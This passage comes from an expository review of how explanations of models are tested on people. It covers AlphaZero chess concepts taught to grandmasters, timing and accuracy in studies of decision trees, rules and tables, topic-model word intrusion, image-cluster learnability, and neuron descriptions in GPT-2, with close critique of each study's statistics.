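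The test had five questions on circuits, followed by five on each of two new tasks in random order. One task was to find a clog in a system of water pipes by measuring the pressure at different points, which has the same structure as the circuit task. The other was to find a number in an ordered list, which has the same structure as a circuit without branches. Learning to divide the possibilities evenly would give someone an advantage in these tasks, but learning only facts about gates and bulbs would not.

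In the preregistered analyses, the three groups did not differ significantly on any task (circuits p = 0.32, water p = 0.85, lists p = 0.41). The generated explanations therefore did not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, and neither did the expert's when all participants were included.

The design may have made a difference between groups harder to detect. Before the circuit questions, everyone saw a worked example that explained why two of the possible tests were equally good, and the other two tasks had similar introductions. The self-learning group therefore received some of the strategy too, and a good score on water pipes could come from that task's introduction instead of transfer from circuits.

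### Gains among people who started well

Ai, Langer and colleagues then looked for differences within subgroups, dividing participants by their performance on the first question into 56 strong starters and 88 others. Among the strong starters, people given the expert's explanations did better on circuits than self-learners (p = 0.046) and people given generated explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. Strong starters given generated explanations did no better than self-learners (p = 0.75).

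For the other two tasks, the researchers also divided the strong starters by how long they spent reading. The expert's explanations helped slow readers on the list task and seemed to help fast readers on the water-pipe task, though only on the harder questions (p = 0.052 against self-learners). There is no obvious reason why the explanations would help slow readers on one task and fast readers on the other. With this many ways to divide the data, a few differences near p = 0.05 are to be expected even if the explanations had no effect.

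The first division has its own problem if the "first question" was the first one in the test, because people would have answered it after the lessons. A good explanation could then have changed who counted as a strong starter, and the groups being compared would no longer be random. Ai, Langer and colleagues found no significant difference in how the three groups were divided, but this does not rule out the problem. They describe the results as exploratory, and confirming them would require a new trial that measures ability before the lessons.

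### Ratings against results

Ai, Langer and colleagues conclude that scores from LLM judges did not predict what people learned. They suggest that the judges gave higher scores for detail and structure, while learners needed a brief rule that took less effort to use than working out the answer. This explanation fits the cognitive window and the contrast between 38 and 320 words.

The evidence for the conclusion is less direct than it sounds. The comparisons are between different kinds of generated explanations, and between generated explanations and the handmade ones from earlier studies. The expert's texts on circuits instead served as reference answers that the judges could consult. The clearest finding is that explanations with high scores did not help people. The judges would probably have preferred those explanations to the expert's short texts, but a direct comparison is needed to settle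 this.

Length may not be the only reason the generated explanations failed. The one for the second lesson seems to get the direction of the current wrong. The learned program and the expert's text both collect the upstream gates whose current must pass through the test point, while the generated text collects the downstream gates that get their power only from that point. In an unbranched chain, this just swaps the two groups, but in a branching circuit it can produce different ones. The investigators considered this explanation correct, but a reader who followed it carefully could have done worse than one who ignored it.

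The result concerns models from 2024 and early 2025, which wrote long answers although they were instructed to be clear and concise. Newer models might avoid the mistake or write less, but only another trial with people could show whether people would then learn more.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

In both of these studies, the investigators already knew the best procedure. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people something nobody had yet described. Their source was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

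AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They looked for such directions in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since those positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late.

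For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at step t of the chosen continuation and z⁻ its activity at the same step of a worse one. A concept is then a list of numbers v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

so that the concept is at least as strong along the better continuation. The inequality is reversed for plans that aim to prevent something. Many lists meet these conditions, and Schut and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. As printed, the conditions would also accept a list made up entirely of zeros, so a working version needs some minimum difference.

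This method yields many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first was for teachability, and it closely resembles an operational test with a machine in place of the learner:

1. Find positions in which the concept explains AlphaZero's choice, and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that plays reasonable chess but agrees with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of these positions.
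3. Train this student to imitate the final version on the training set.
4. Count how often the two choose the same move on the test set.
5. Compare the result with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on positions that illustrate a concept learned to apply it much faster than students trained on random positions. Requiring that a suitable student exist for each concept eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

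The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity in AlphaZero's games than from the activity in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. Passing the filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but humans may still have thought of it.

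### Four grandmasters before and after

The learners were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the best players in the world. Each studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they looked for the best move. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues do not say which results belong to which player.

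| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The 2025 version gives the fourth player's change as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16. Nearly half of the total gain came from the first player, who had solved nothing before. Someone who does badly at first because of bad luck will usually improve the next time, even without learning anything.

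Schut and colleagues also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles with a reported standard error of 0.12, making the gain about seven times its standard error. That standard error can't be right if it describes the variation between concepts. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.32, so p is at least about 0.02. A sign test, which counts only the eight improvements and two declines, gives p ≈ 0.11. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

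### What the missing control group could have shown

Even if the players clearly improved, that would not show that they had learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the second phase may have encouraged players to look for more complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They think players at this level already do this and are less likely to be influenced in this way. But a player who has just seen a dozen surprising moves by AlphaZero has good reason to look for another, especially when the score depends on matching its choice.

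The study used a control that would have answered this question, but only for the machine students. Some of these students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which separates learning a concept from learning how AlphaZero plays. A comparable group of human players could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before solving the same final puzzles. World-class players are scarce, but each of the four could also have served as their own control by solving some final puzzles on concepts they had not studied.

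Without such a comparison, the study cannot test Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The players did not learn from positions alone, so there is no self-learning score to subtract. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It is evidence that very strong players can move closer to AlphaZero's choices after brief study, which was not obvious beforehand.

The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret because it treats a good alternative move as a mistake. In the third phase, Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. They suggest that these players had learned the concept but trusted strategies they knew better. If so, the scores understate what players learned. But strong players mention many moves that they reject, so the comments are evidence of learning only if players mentioned AlphaZero's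 moves less often in the first phase.

### A concept that a player learned and one that a player did not

For one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles but, after studying them, found it in two of four new ones. In one of the first puzzles, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen for a lasting advantage. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but Schut and colleagues consider the plan that follows from it potentially new. The two new positions the player solved also combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's.

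Another concept involved using extra space on the board despite having fewer pieces or pawns. One player found AlphaZero's pawn move in a first-phase puzzle, but not all of the plan behind it. In a third-phase puzzle, the same player considered the right move but rejected it because the opponent could keep the extra material. By AlphaZero's evaluation, the opponent's rook would end up badly placed. A correct answer in the first phase therefore did not guarantee that the player understood the concept, which is a general weakness of scoring single moves.

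The players never saw a name or description of any concept. Schut and colleagues offer descriptions but warn that these may miss much of what a concept involves, and they admit it is not obvious what the puzzles for the first concept have in common. Because none of the concepts had a correct public name, the study could test only whether players could apply them.

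## Time as a measure in studies of rules, trees and tables

Hypothesis H1 treats time as a sign of difficulty, but researchers use the word "time" for four different quantities:

- Study time runs from when people first see an explanation until they start the test. This is the inspection time, T, in the definitions.
- Time to answer runs from when a question appears until the person submits an answer.
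- Time to name runs from the request for a name until the person gives one.
- Total time on task covers all of these and any pauses in between.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. If the explanation stays on the screen, someone who skims it and looks up each rule as needed has a shorter study time but a longer time to answer than someone who learns the rules first. The correlation of −0.38 in the family experiment was with total time, whereas most studies of rules, trees and tables measure time to answer, which includes time spent reading the model if it stays in view.

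### What a long or short time can mean

A long response time can reflect difficulty or care, but it can also reflect slow reading or an interruption such as a phone call. The interface can add time too. In one task in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), deeper questions required more mouse clicks, so they took longer even for someone who saw the answer at once.

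Investigators can remove some of these influences. Piltaver and colleagues compared each person's times on different trees, so slow readers did not distort the comparison, and they used medians because a few interrupted answers can greatly raise a mean. Neither step shows whether a person was slow because of confusion or care, so investigators still need to measure accuracy.

Short times are just as ambiguous. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes a test of a decision-support tool with health workers. Those who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds per case when it gave an explanation and 48 seconds when it did not (p = 0.04). The investigators interpret the faster decisions as over-reliance, meaning that people accepted the advice without checking it. Practice could also explain the difference, because the cases with explanations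 came second. Either way, the ten-second difference is not evidence that anyone understood the tool better.

People also don't necessarily slow down when an explanation is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on clinical decisions, people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the time. People probably spent the extra seven seconds reading, and the added time doesn't show whether they noticed the mistakes.

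### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) used time to compare three ways of presenting a model. Business students with no experience of any of the formats answered questions on credit scoring. They had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The investigators recorded how long each answer took, whether it was right and how confident the student was.

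The students were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. All three measures favoured the same format, so choosing the best one did not require weighing speed against accuracy.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable decision sets*, compared two kinds of rules. In a decision set, each rule stands alone. In a decision list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so a reader must check the first four rules before using the fifth. According to the summary by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, people were faster and more accurate with decision sets when describing which cases a model puts in a class. One would expect this from the extra checking,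 but a correct description based on a decision list may also have to mention exceptions from earlier rules, so some of the time difference could come from having more to say.

Both studies compare complete formats, so a designer can use them to choose a format but not to identify which of its properties explains the result. Piltaver et al. and Lage et al. each kept the format fixed and varied its parts.

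### What slows people down in a tree

Piltaver and colleagues built trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, using well-known properties. The trees had 3 to 11 end points, or leaves. Sixty-nine people answered questions about the trees, and 52 of them completed the whole survey. The order of the questions varied so that practice would affect every question equally. After each task, respondents saw how they compared with the best, average and worst performers, which encouraged them to be quick and correct.

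| Task | What people had to do | Mean time to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find an animal's class | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say what would have to change for the animal to be in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

"Explain" was the hardest task measured by time, but "discover" was the hardest measured by accuracy, with more than twice as many mistakes. "Explain" may have taken longest because it required more clicks for deeper questions.

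Measuring only time can make two groups look more alike than they are. On the "discover" questions, data-mining experts took a median of about 20 seconds and students about 23, but the experts got 89 percent right and the students 64 percent.

Question depth, meaning how far down the tree a reader has to go to find the answer, slowed people more than any other property except negation. On "classify", deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, even though each question needed only one click. The number of leaves mattered less, and only for questions that were not trivial. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the number of steps in one prediction. When people rated how comprehensible each whole tree was, their average ratings followed the number of leaves almost perfectly (correlation 0.97). These results are compatible because the ratings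 cover the whole tree, while the times cover single questions. Negated statements also lowered accuracy.

Depth did not affect accuracy on "classify". Fürnkranz and colleagues call this approach to comprehensibility very similar to their own, but their definition counts only mistakes. By that definition, a tree that takes people twice as long to apply is no less comprehensible if they still get the answers right. Measuring time can show differences between models that accuracy misses when nearly everyone answers correctly.

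### New concepts, extra lines and repeated terms

Lage and colleagues wrote decision sets by hand about what aliens want to eat or which medicine they need, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A typical line might be that an alien wants dairy products or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to choose a recommendation that the rules allowed, check a given recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would change the recommendation.

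Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three about food and three about medicine, and recruited 150 people for each. After they excluded people who failed the practice questions, 367 of the 900 remained. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, timed each question from when it appeared until the participant submitted an answer, and analysed times only for correct answers. They also subtracted each person's average time to allow for slow readers.

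| What increased | Range tested | Extra time for each one added |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | about 6 s |
| Terms in each outcome | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 s (not significant) |

New concepts had a significant effect in both settings. Lines and outcome terms had significant effects in only one of them after correction for the number of tests, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which one. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

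A new concept thus seems to add about as much time as five or six extra lines, but the comparison is not quite fair. Lage and colleagues made every answer depend on all the concepts so that readers could not skip any, whereas readers could scan the extra lines for the one that applied and ignore the rest. The six seconds may therefore mostly be the time it takes to look up one more thing, and an extra line that readers could not skip might add nearly as much.

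Lage and colleagues presented each concept either as a name with a separate definition or as conditions written out wherever it applied. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out. Schmid and colleagues had expected naming concepts through invented predicates to help, but here each named concept appeared only twice, so naming it saved little text and readers had to look at another line for the definition. Names might be faster in a program like "great-grandparent", where one auxiliary relation replaces dozens of symbols. Lage and colleagues also leave open whether people would use a familiar concept faster.

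People were faster when the conditions were written out, but they were also slightly less accurate in both settings. Neither difference in accuracy was significant (p = 0.093 and p = 0.222). If the drop is real, people gained some of the speed by giving up accuracy.

### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can usually trade accuracy for speed, and how far they do so depends on the instructions as well as the explanation. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, and accuracy fell sharply. As time ran out, people preferred to submit something rather than leave a question unanswered. In the main experiments, which put accuracy first, harder explanations slowed people down instead. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, these differences would have appeared in accuracy rather than time.

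A finding that complexity "affects time but not accuracy" therefore depends partly on what investigators asked people to do. The same decision set might lower accuracy in an emergency room, where staff can't take another 20 seconds.

The trade-off remains even when only correct answers are analysed. If only the ablest readers answer correctly when an explanation is hard, their times may make it look easier than it is. This matters little for the comparisons between concepts and lines, since accuracy hardly changed. It matters more for the comparison between tasks, because people made significantly more mistakes when reasoning about a changed fact than when choosing a recommendation.

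Suppose four people each answer 20 true-or-false questions with model A and 20 with model B. These invented results show the average seconds per question and the number of correct answers.

| Person | A: seconds | A: correct | B: seconds | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | 28 | 19 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| 4 | 26 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| Mean | 20 | 15 (75%) | 30 | 19 (95%) |

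Model A is better by time and model B by accuracy. A simple combined score divides the mean time by the share of correct answers, which gives the number of seconds per correct answer:

A: 20 / 0.75 = 26.7 seconds

B: 30 / 0.95 = 31.6 seconds

This score favours A, but it rewards guessing. Someone who ignores the model and guesses in two seconds gets half the answers right, which takes four seconds per correct answer and is a better score than any in the table. If people either know an answer or guess, and P is the share of correct answers, they know a share of 2P − 1. That is 50 percent for A and 90 percent for B. The time per known answer is then 40 seconds for A and 33.3 for B, so the corrected score favours B. The ranking depends on which score the investigator chooses after the experiment, which is a good reason to report accuracy and time separately as well.

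Psychologists often use a model of how people decide instead of a fixed formula. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, a test of such models, starts from the point that being faster or more accurate does not necessarily mean being better at a task. A cognitive model describes the steps that lead to an answer, and an investigator uses it to infer ability from speed and accuracy together. In the diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. The rate v describes how quickly useful evidence builds up, and the distance a between the limits describes how much evidence the person wants before answering. In its simplest form, with mean decision time t in seconds and no preference for either answer,

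v = √( ln(P/(1 − P)) · (2P − 1) / (2t) )

a = ln(P/(1 − P)) / v

For model A, v is 0.12 and a is 9.4, and for model B, v is 0.21 and a is 14.0. On this account, people got useful evidence from B almost twice as fast but took longer because they were more cautious with it. The individual results also fit this account. Person 1 spent less time per question with B than person 4 did with A, and got more answers right (18 compared with 16).

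The calculation assumes that all the time goes into deciding. Subtracting five seconds per question for reading would leave B ahead. A more serious problem is that the diffusion model was developed for quick choices, often made in about a second. Working through a rule for half a minute involves separate steps, and a reader may go back to correct one of them. Before using the model on such data, an investigator would have to check that it fits the whole spread of response times.

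### Learning to a fixed standard

An experiment can also keep accuracy fixed and measure how long people need to reach it. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* with 186 people, nearly all without military experience. Participants had to decide whether vehicles approaching a checkpoint were civilian or hostile, based on the number of occupants, whether the vehicle slowed down and whether there were other signs of a threat.

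Each participant had three minutes to learn one of three models. The sparse tree could lead to a decision after one question, the complete tree always required three, and the risk table listed all eight combinations. The models gave the same answers, so only the presentation differed. Participants then applied their model to videos until they had classified each combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. After each trial, they could study feedback for up to 15 seconds or skip it. About 12 to 15 minutes after they finished learning, they had to reproduce the model in a surprise memory test.

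| Measure | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials to reach the standard (median) | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Total time studying feedback (median) | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mistakes per trial (mean) | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Score on the memory test (mean) | 98% | 91% | 82% |

The sparse tree did better than each of the other models on all four measures, and every difference was statistically significant. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but they label most of the pairwise differences small or medium. The times also leave out people who apparently never realised that they could skip the feedback (36 according to the text, though the group sizes imply 33). Some of them may instead have taken a long time because they needed to study the feedback.

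The table's poor result need not conflict with the students' preference for tables in the credit-scoring study, because a format can be quick to consult but slow to learn. Looking up an entry is easy while the table is in view, but Keller and colleagues instead measured how quickly people learned a model and how well they remembered it. Eight separate entries are a lot to remember, and nine people with the risk table reported replacing them with a single rule: shoot if there is only one occupant and at least one other sign of a threat.

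### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A model that people learn easily can still mislead them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people on New York apartment prices. They measured errors in dollars rather than time in seconds. In the first experiment, people saw either the formula or only the predictions of a model that used two or eight features of an apartment. All versions made the same predictions. For each apartment, people estimated what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

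People who saw the formula with two features predicted the model best (p < 0.001). Those who saw the formula with eight features predicted it worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. But being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

The investigators also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed it.

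Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment. The third experiment fits this explanation, although it also changed which earlier estimate people saw when they gave their final one. If making an estimate first does help, a slower procedure can lead to better decisions but would look worse in a comparison of response times alone.

### When time is a proxy and when it is a cost

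Time is a usable proxy for difficulty when people answer nearly all the questions correctly with both models, have the same instructions and need the same number of clicks. "Classify" in the survey of trees comes close to meeting these conditions. Accuracy was 98 percent, so a tree is unlikely to be faster merely because people make more mistakes with it. The comparison is safer if the same people use both models in varying order. Even then, longer times show that a model takes more work to apply, not that it is harder to understand, because a reader who fully understands a ten-step rule still needs time to go through the steps.

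When accuracy differs, time is a separate consideration, and its importance depends on the use. A soldier at a checkpoint has only seconds to decide, so a slow correct answer may be no more useful than a wrong one, whereas a scientist can spend a week studying a new theory. Study time also matters less if people learn a rule once and apply it for years, while they spend time answering in every case.

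Converting time differences into total hours can help readers judge whether they matter. Keller and colleagues estimate that the sparse tree could save several hundred hours when training 5,000 soldiers. Their average feedback times imply a saving of about 90 hours compared with the complete tree and 140 compared with the risk table, or between one and two minutes per soldier. The difference in error rates is the stronger reason to choose the sparse tree, because a mistake in this task can kill someone.

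## Naming as a measure for topics, neurons and features

In the family experiment, the raters could mark "grandparent" right and "related" wrong because they knew what each program defined. Predicate recognition, R, always depends on knowing the correct answer, and a neural network doesn't come with one. Suppose a network sorts a million photographs into groups, and an investigator looks through one group and calls it "beach scenes". Nobody has a correct name to check this against, and if the group matches no category that people have a word for, no correct name exists.

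Researchers can build a partial answer key for naming neurons by labelling images with many concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes how Bau and colleagues collected such images and measured how much each concept's label overlapped with a neuron's activity. The best name is the label with the most overlap, but it can only come from the list of labelled concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that methods relying on this collection did poorly on the later parts of two image networks, probably because it lacked concepts such as animal species.

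The usual solution is to judge a name by whether someone else can use it. One person or language model writes a name or short description, and a second person or model, who knows only that description, tries to pick out new instances. The network supplies the right answers, since it has already placed each photograph inside or outside the group. This makes naming a test of application, like comprehensibility (C) but with a description in place of a program. Several related tests leave out the name and measure only whether people can recognise a concept.

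### Word intrusion in topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each group, or topic, gives every word a probability, and researchers usually present a topic by listing its most probable words. One topic from *New York Times* articles included "computer", "technology", "phone" and "internet". Researchers had long treated such lists as meaningful themes without testing whether readers saw a theme in them. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, noted that there is no gold-standard list of topics to check them against, and devised a test that doesn't need one:

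1. Choose a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out merely because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one does not belong.

Most people readily find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the intruder. Guessing among six words gives a score of one in six, or 0.17.

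A low score can also mean that people saw a clear category that differs from the model's. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real one. The seven recognised politics rather than guessing, but the model had included "taxis" in the topic even though it doesn't fit.

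Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The standard measure of quality was how well a model predicts the words of documents it has not seen. The correlated topic model usually did best on that measure, but people found its intruders least often. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have lower precision. The test itself may explain part of this, because the correlated topic model produces related topics, and an intruder from one may fit quite well in another. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility. A model with 150 topics may have the same problem because its topics are closer together.

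They also tested whether topics fit documents. People read a title and the first few sentences, then chose which of four topics did not belong. Three were the document's most probable topics and one was a random improbable one. The score compares the probabilities that the model gave to the real intruder and to the topic the person chose:

score = log(probability of the real intruder) − log(probability of the chosen topic)

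If the real intruder has a probability of 0.001 and the person picks a topic with a probability of 0.1, the score is −4.6 in natural logarithms. Picking the real intruder gives 0, and wrongly picking a topic with a low probability lowers the score less than picking the main topic. The article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored near 0, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored among the lowest.

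Word intrusion remains in use. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes it as a behavioural test of whether people recognise an identifiable category, in contrast to the common practice of having them rate topics on a three-point scale. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have mostly applied it to general collections and rarely to specialised ones, partly because human annotators are expensive. That paper adds a test called topic word mixing, in which people identify sets of words that combine different topics. This addresses a weakness of word intrusion, on which a model could do well even if it produced twenty near-copies of one sensible topic.

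None of these tests requires a person to name the topic. Someone can reject "apple" without thinking of the word "animals", so a high score shows only that people could probably name the topic.

### Learnability and describability of image groups

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, measured separately whether people can recognise a concept and whether a description can convey it. They studied groups of photographs formed using SeLa and MoCo, two systems that learn from unlabelled images. Earlier researchers had asked people to name such groups, a method Laina and colleagues considered subjective even after averaging many answers.

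In the learnability test, a person sees ten images from a group, then picks which of two new images belongs to it. One is from the group and the other is from anywhere outside it. In the describability test, a short written description replaces the ten images. Both scores are the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50 percent. Each person could answer at most one describability question a day about the same group, which kept people from learning the group from the questions.

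The images came from ImageNet, a collection in which every photograph has one of 1,000 labels. A group's purity is 1 if all its images share a label, and it falls as the labels become more mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the purity ranges, with ten groups in each. The last row covers 20 of ImageNet's own categories, described by their official names.

| Groups | Purity | Ten images | Description by a person | Generated description |
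|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet | – | 99.0 | 95.6 | – |

People learned groups of moderate purity almost perfectly, even though these groups match no single ImageNet label. An investigator who scored names against the labels would have counted them as failures.

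ImageNet's categories have correct names, but the names helped people less than ten pictures did. The difference of 3.4 points is statistically reliable and may arise because not everyone knows every name. A correct name is therefore not always the most useful guide to a concept.

The difference between the columns resembles the explanatory effect, with a description as the explanation. For the least pure SeLa groups, a person's description scored 12 points higher than the images. Laina and colleagues give "low quality photo" as an example of a description that clarifies something a handful of pictures does not. For the least pure MoCo groups, the description scored 11.5 points lower than the images, so people could learn something from these pictures that the descriptions left out.

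All these scores come from an easy comparison, in which the wrong image came from a random group. When it came from the most similar group instead, people who had seen ten images chose correctly only 55 to 75 percent of the time. Each system had formed 3,000 groups from images with 1,000 labels, so many groups are subdivisions of a familiar category. SeLa, for instance, separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball. The name "volleyball" is enough to distinguish either group from random photographs, but not from the other group.

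An automatic check by Laina and colleagues shows that descriptions can score well when there are two choices but poorly when there are thousands. They used each generated description as a query in an image search and passed the results to SeLa. In 91 percent of two-way comparisons, SeLa gave an image found with a group's description a higher probability of belonging to that group than an image found for another group. But when all 3,000 groups were possible answers, SeLa assigned only 8 percent of the images to the right one. Images from a search engine may differ from ImageNet's, so a good description could also fail this check.

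### Predicting what activates a vision unit

A neuron, or unit, is a small part of a neural network that produces a number, called its activation, for each input. A high activation suggests that the input contains something the neuron responds to. To find out what that is, researchers look at the images with the highest activations. They can also generate an image and adjust it step by step until the activation is as high as possible, a method called feature visualisation. The results are often striking, but it was unclear how much people could learn about the neuron from them.

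In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well example images help people predict what activates a unit in GoogLeNet, an image network. Ten participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92 percent of the time with natural photographs as references, 82 percent with generated images, and about half the time with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with generated images, and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers.

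A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for generated images and 73 percent for photographs. A single picture shows many things at once, and more examples let people see what the pictures have in common.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with more than 1,900 people on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. With photographs, people scored around 80 percent on every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then.

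These scores depend on using the most extreme images. In a harder version, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but took the new ones from slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with generated images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people predicted well in the easy version were not necessarily among the predictable ones in the harder version.

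Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited. The harder version of their test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, but they found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which is evidence against this. However, the two new images in the harder version also differ less in activation, so performance would probably drop somewhat even among people with the right concept. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs may still be unable to say which of two photographs, each with a small dog in the background, activates it more.

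Participants never had to put the concept into words. The results still limit how informative a name can be, because a person who names a unit after its top images has seen only its most predictable behaviour.

### Descriptions of neurons and features in language models

Language models have too many neurons for people to write and test a description of each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for both tasks in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method, called simulation scoring, is a form of forward simulation in which a language model replaces the person.

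OpenAI's summary under the same title reports that most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. A low score doesn't show whether the description is bad or the neuron has no short description. OpenAI notes that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

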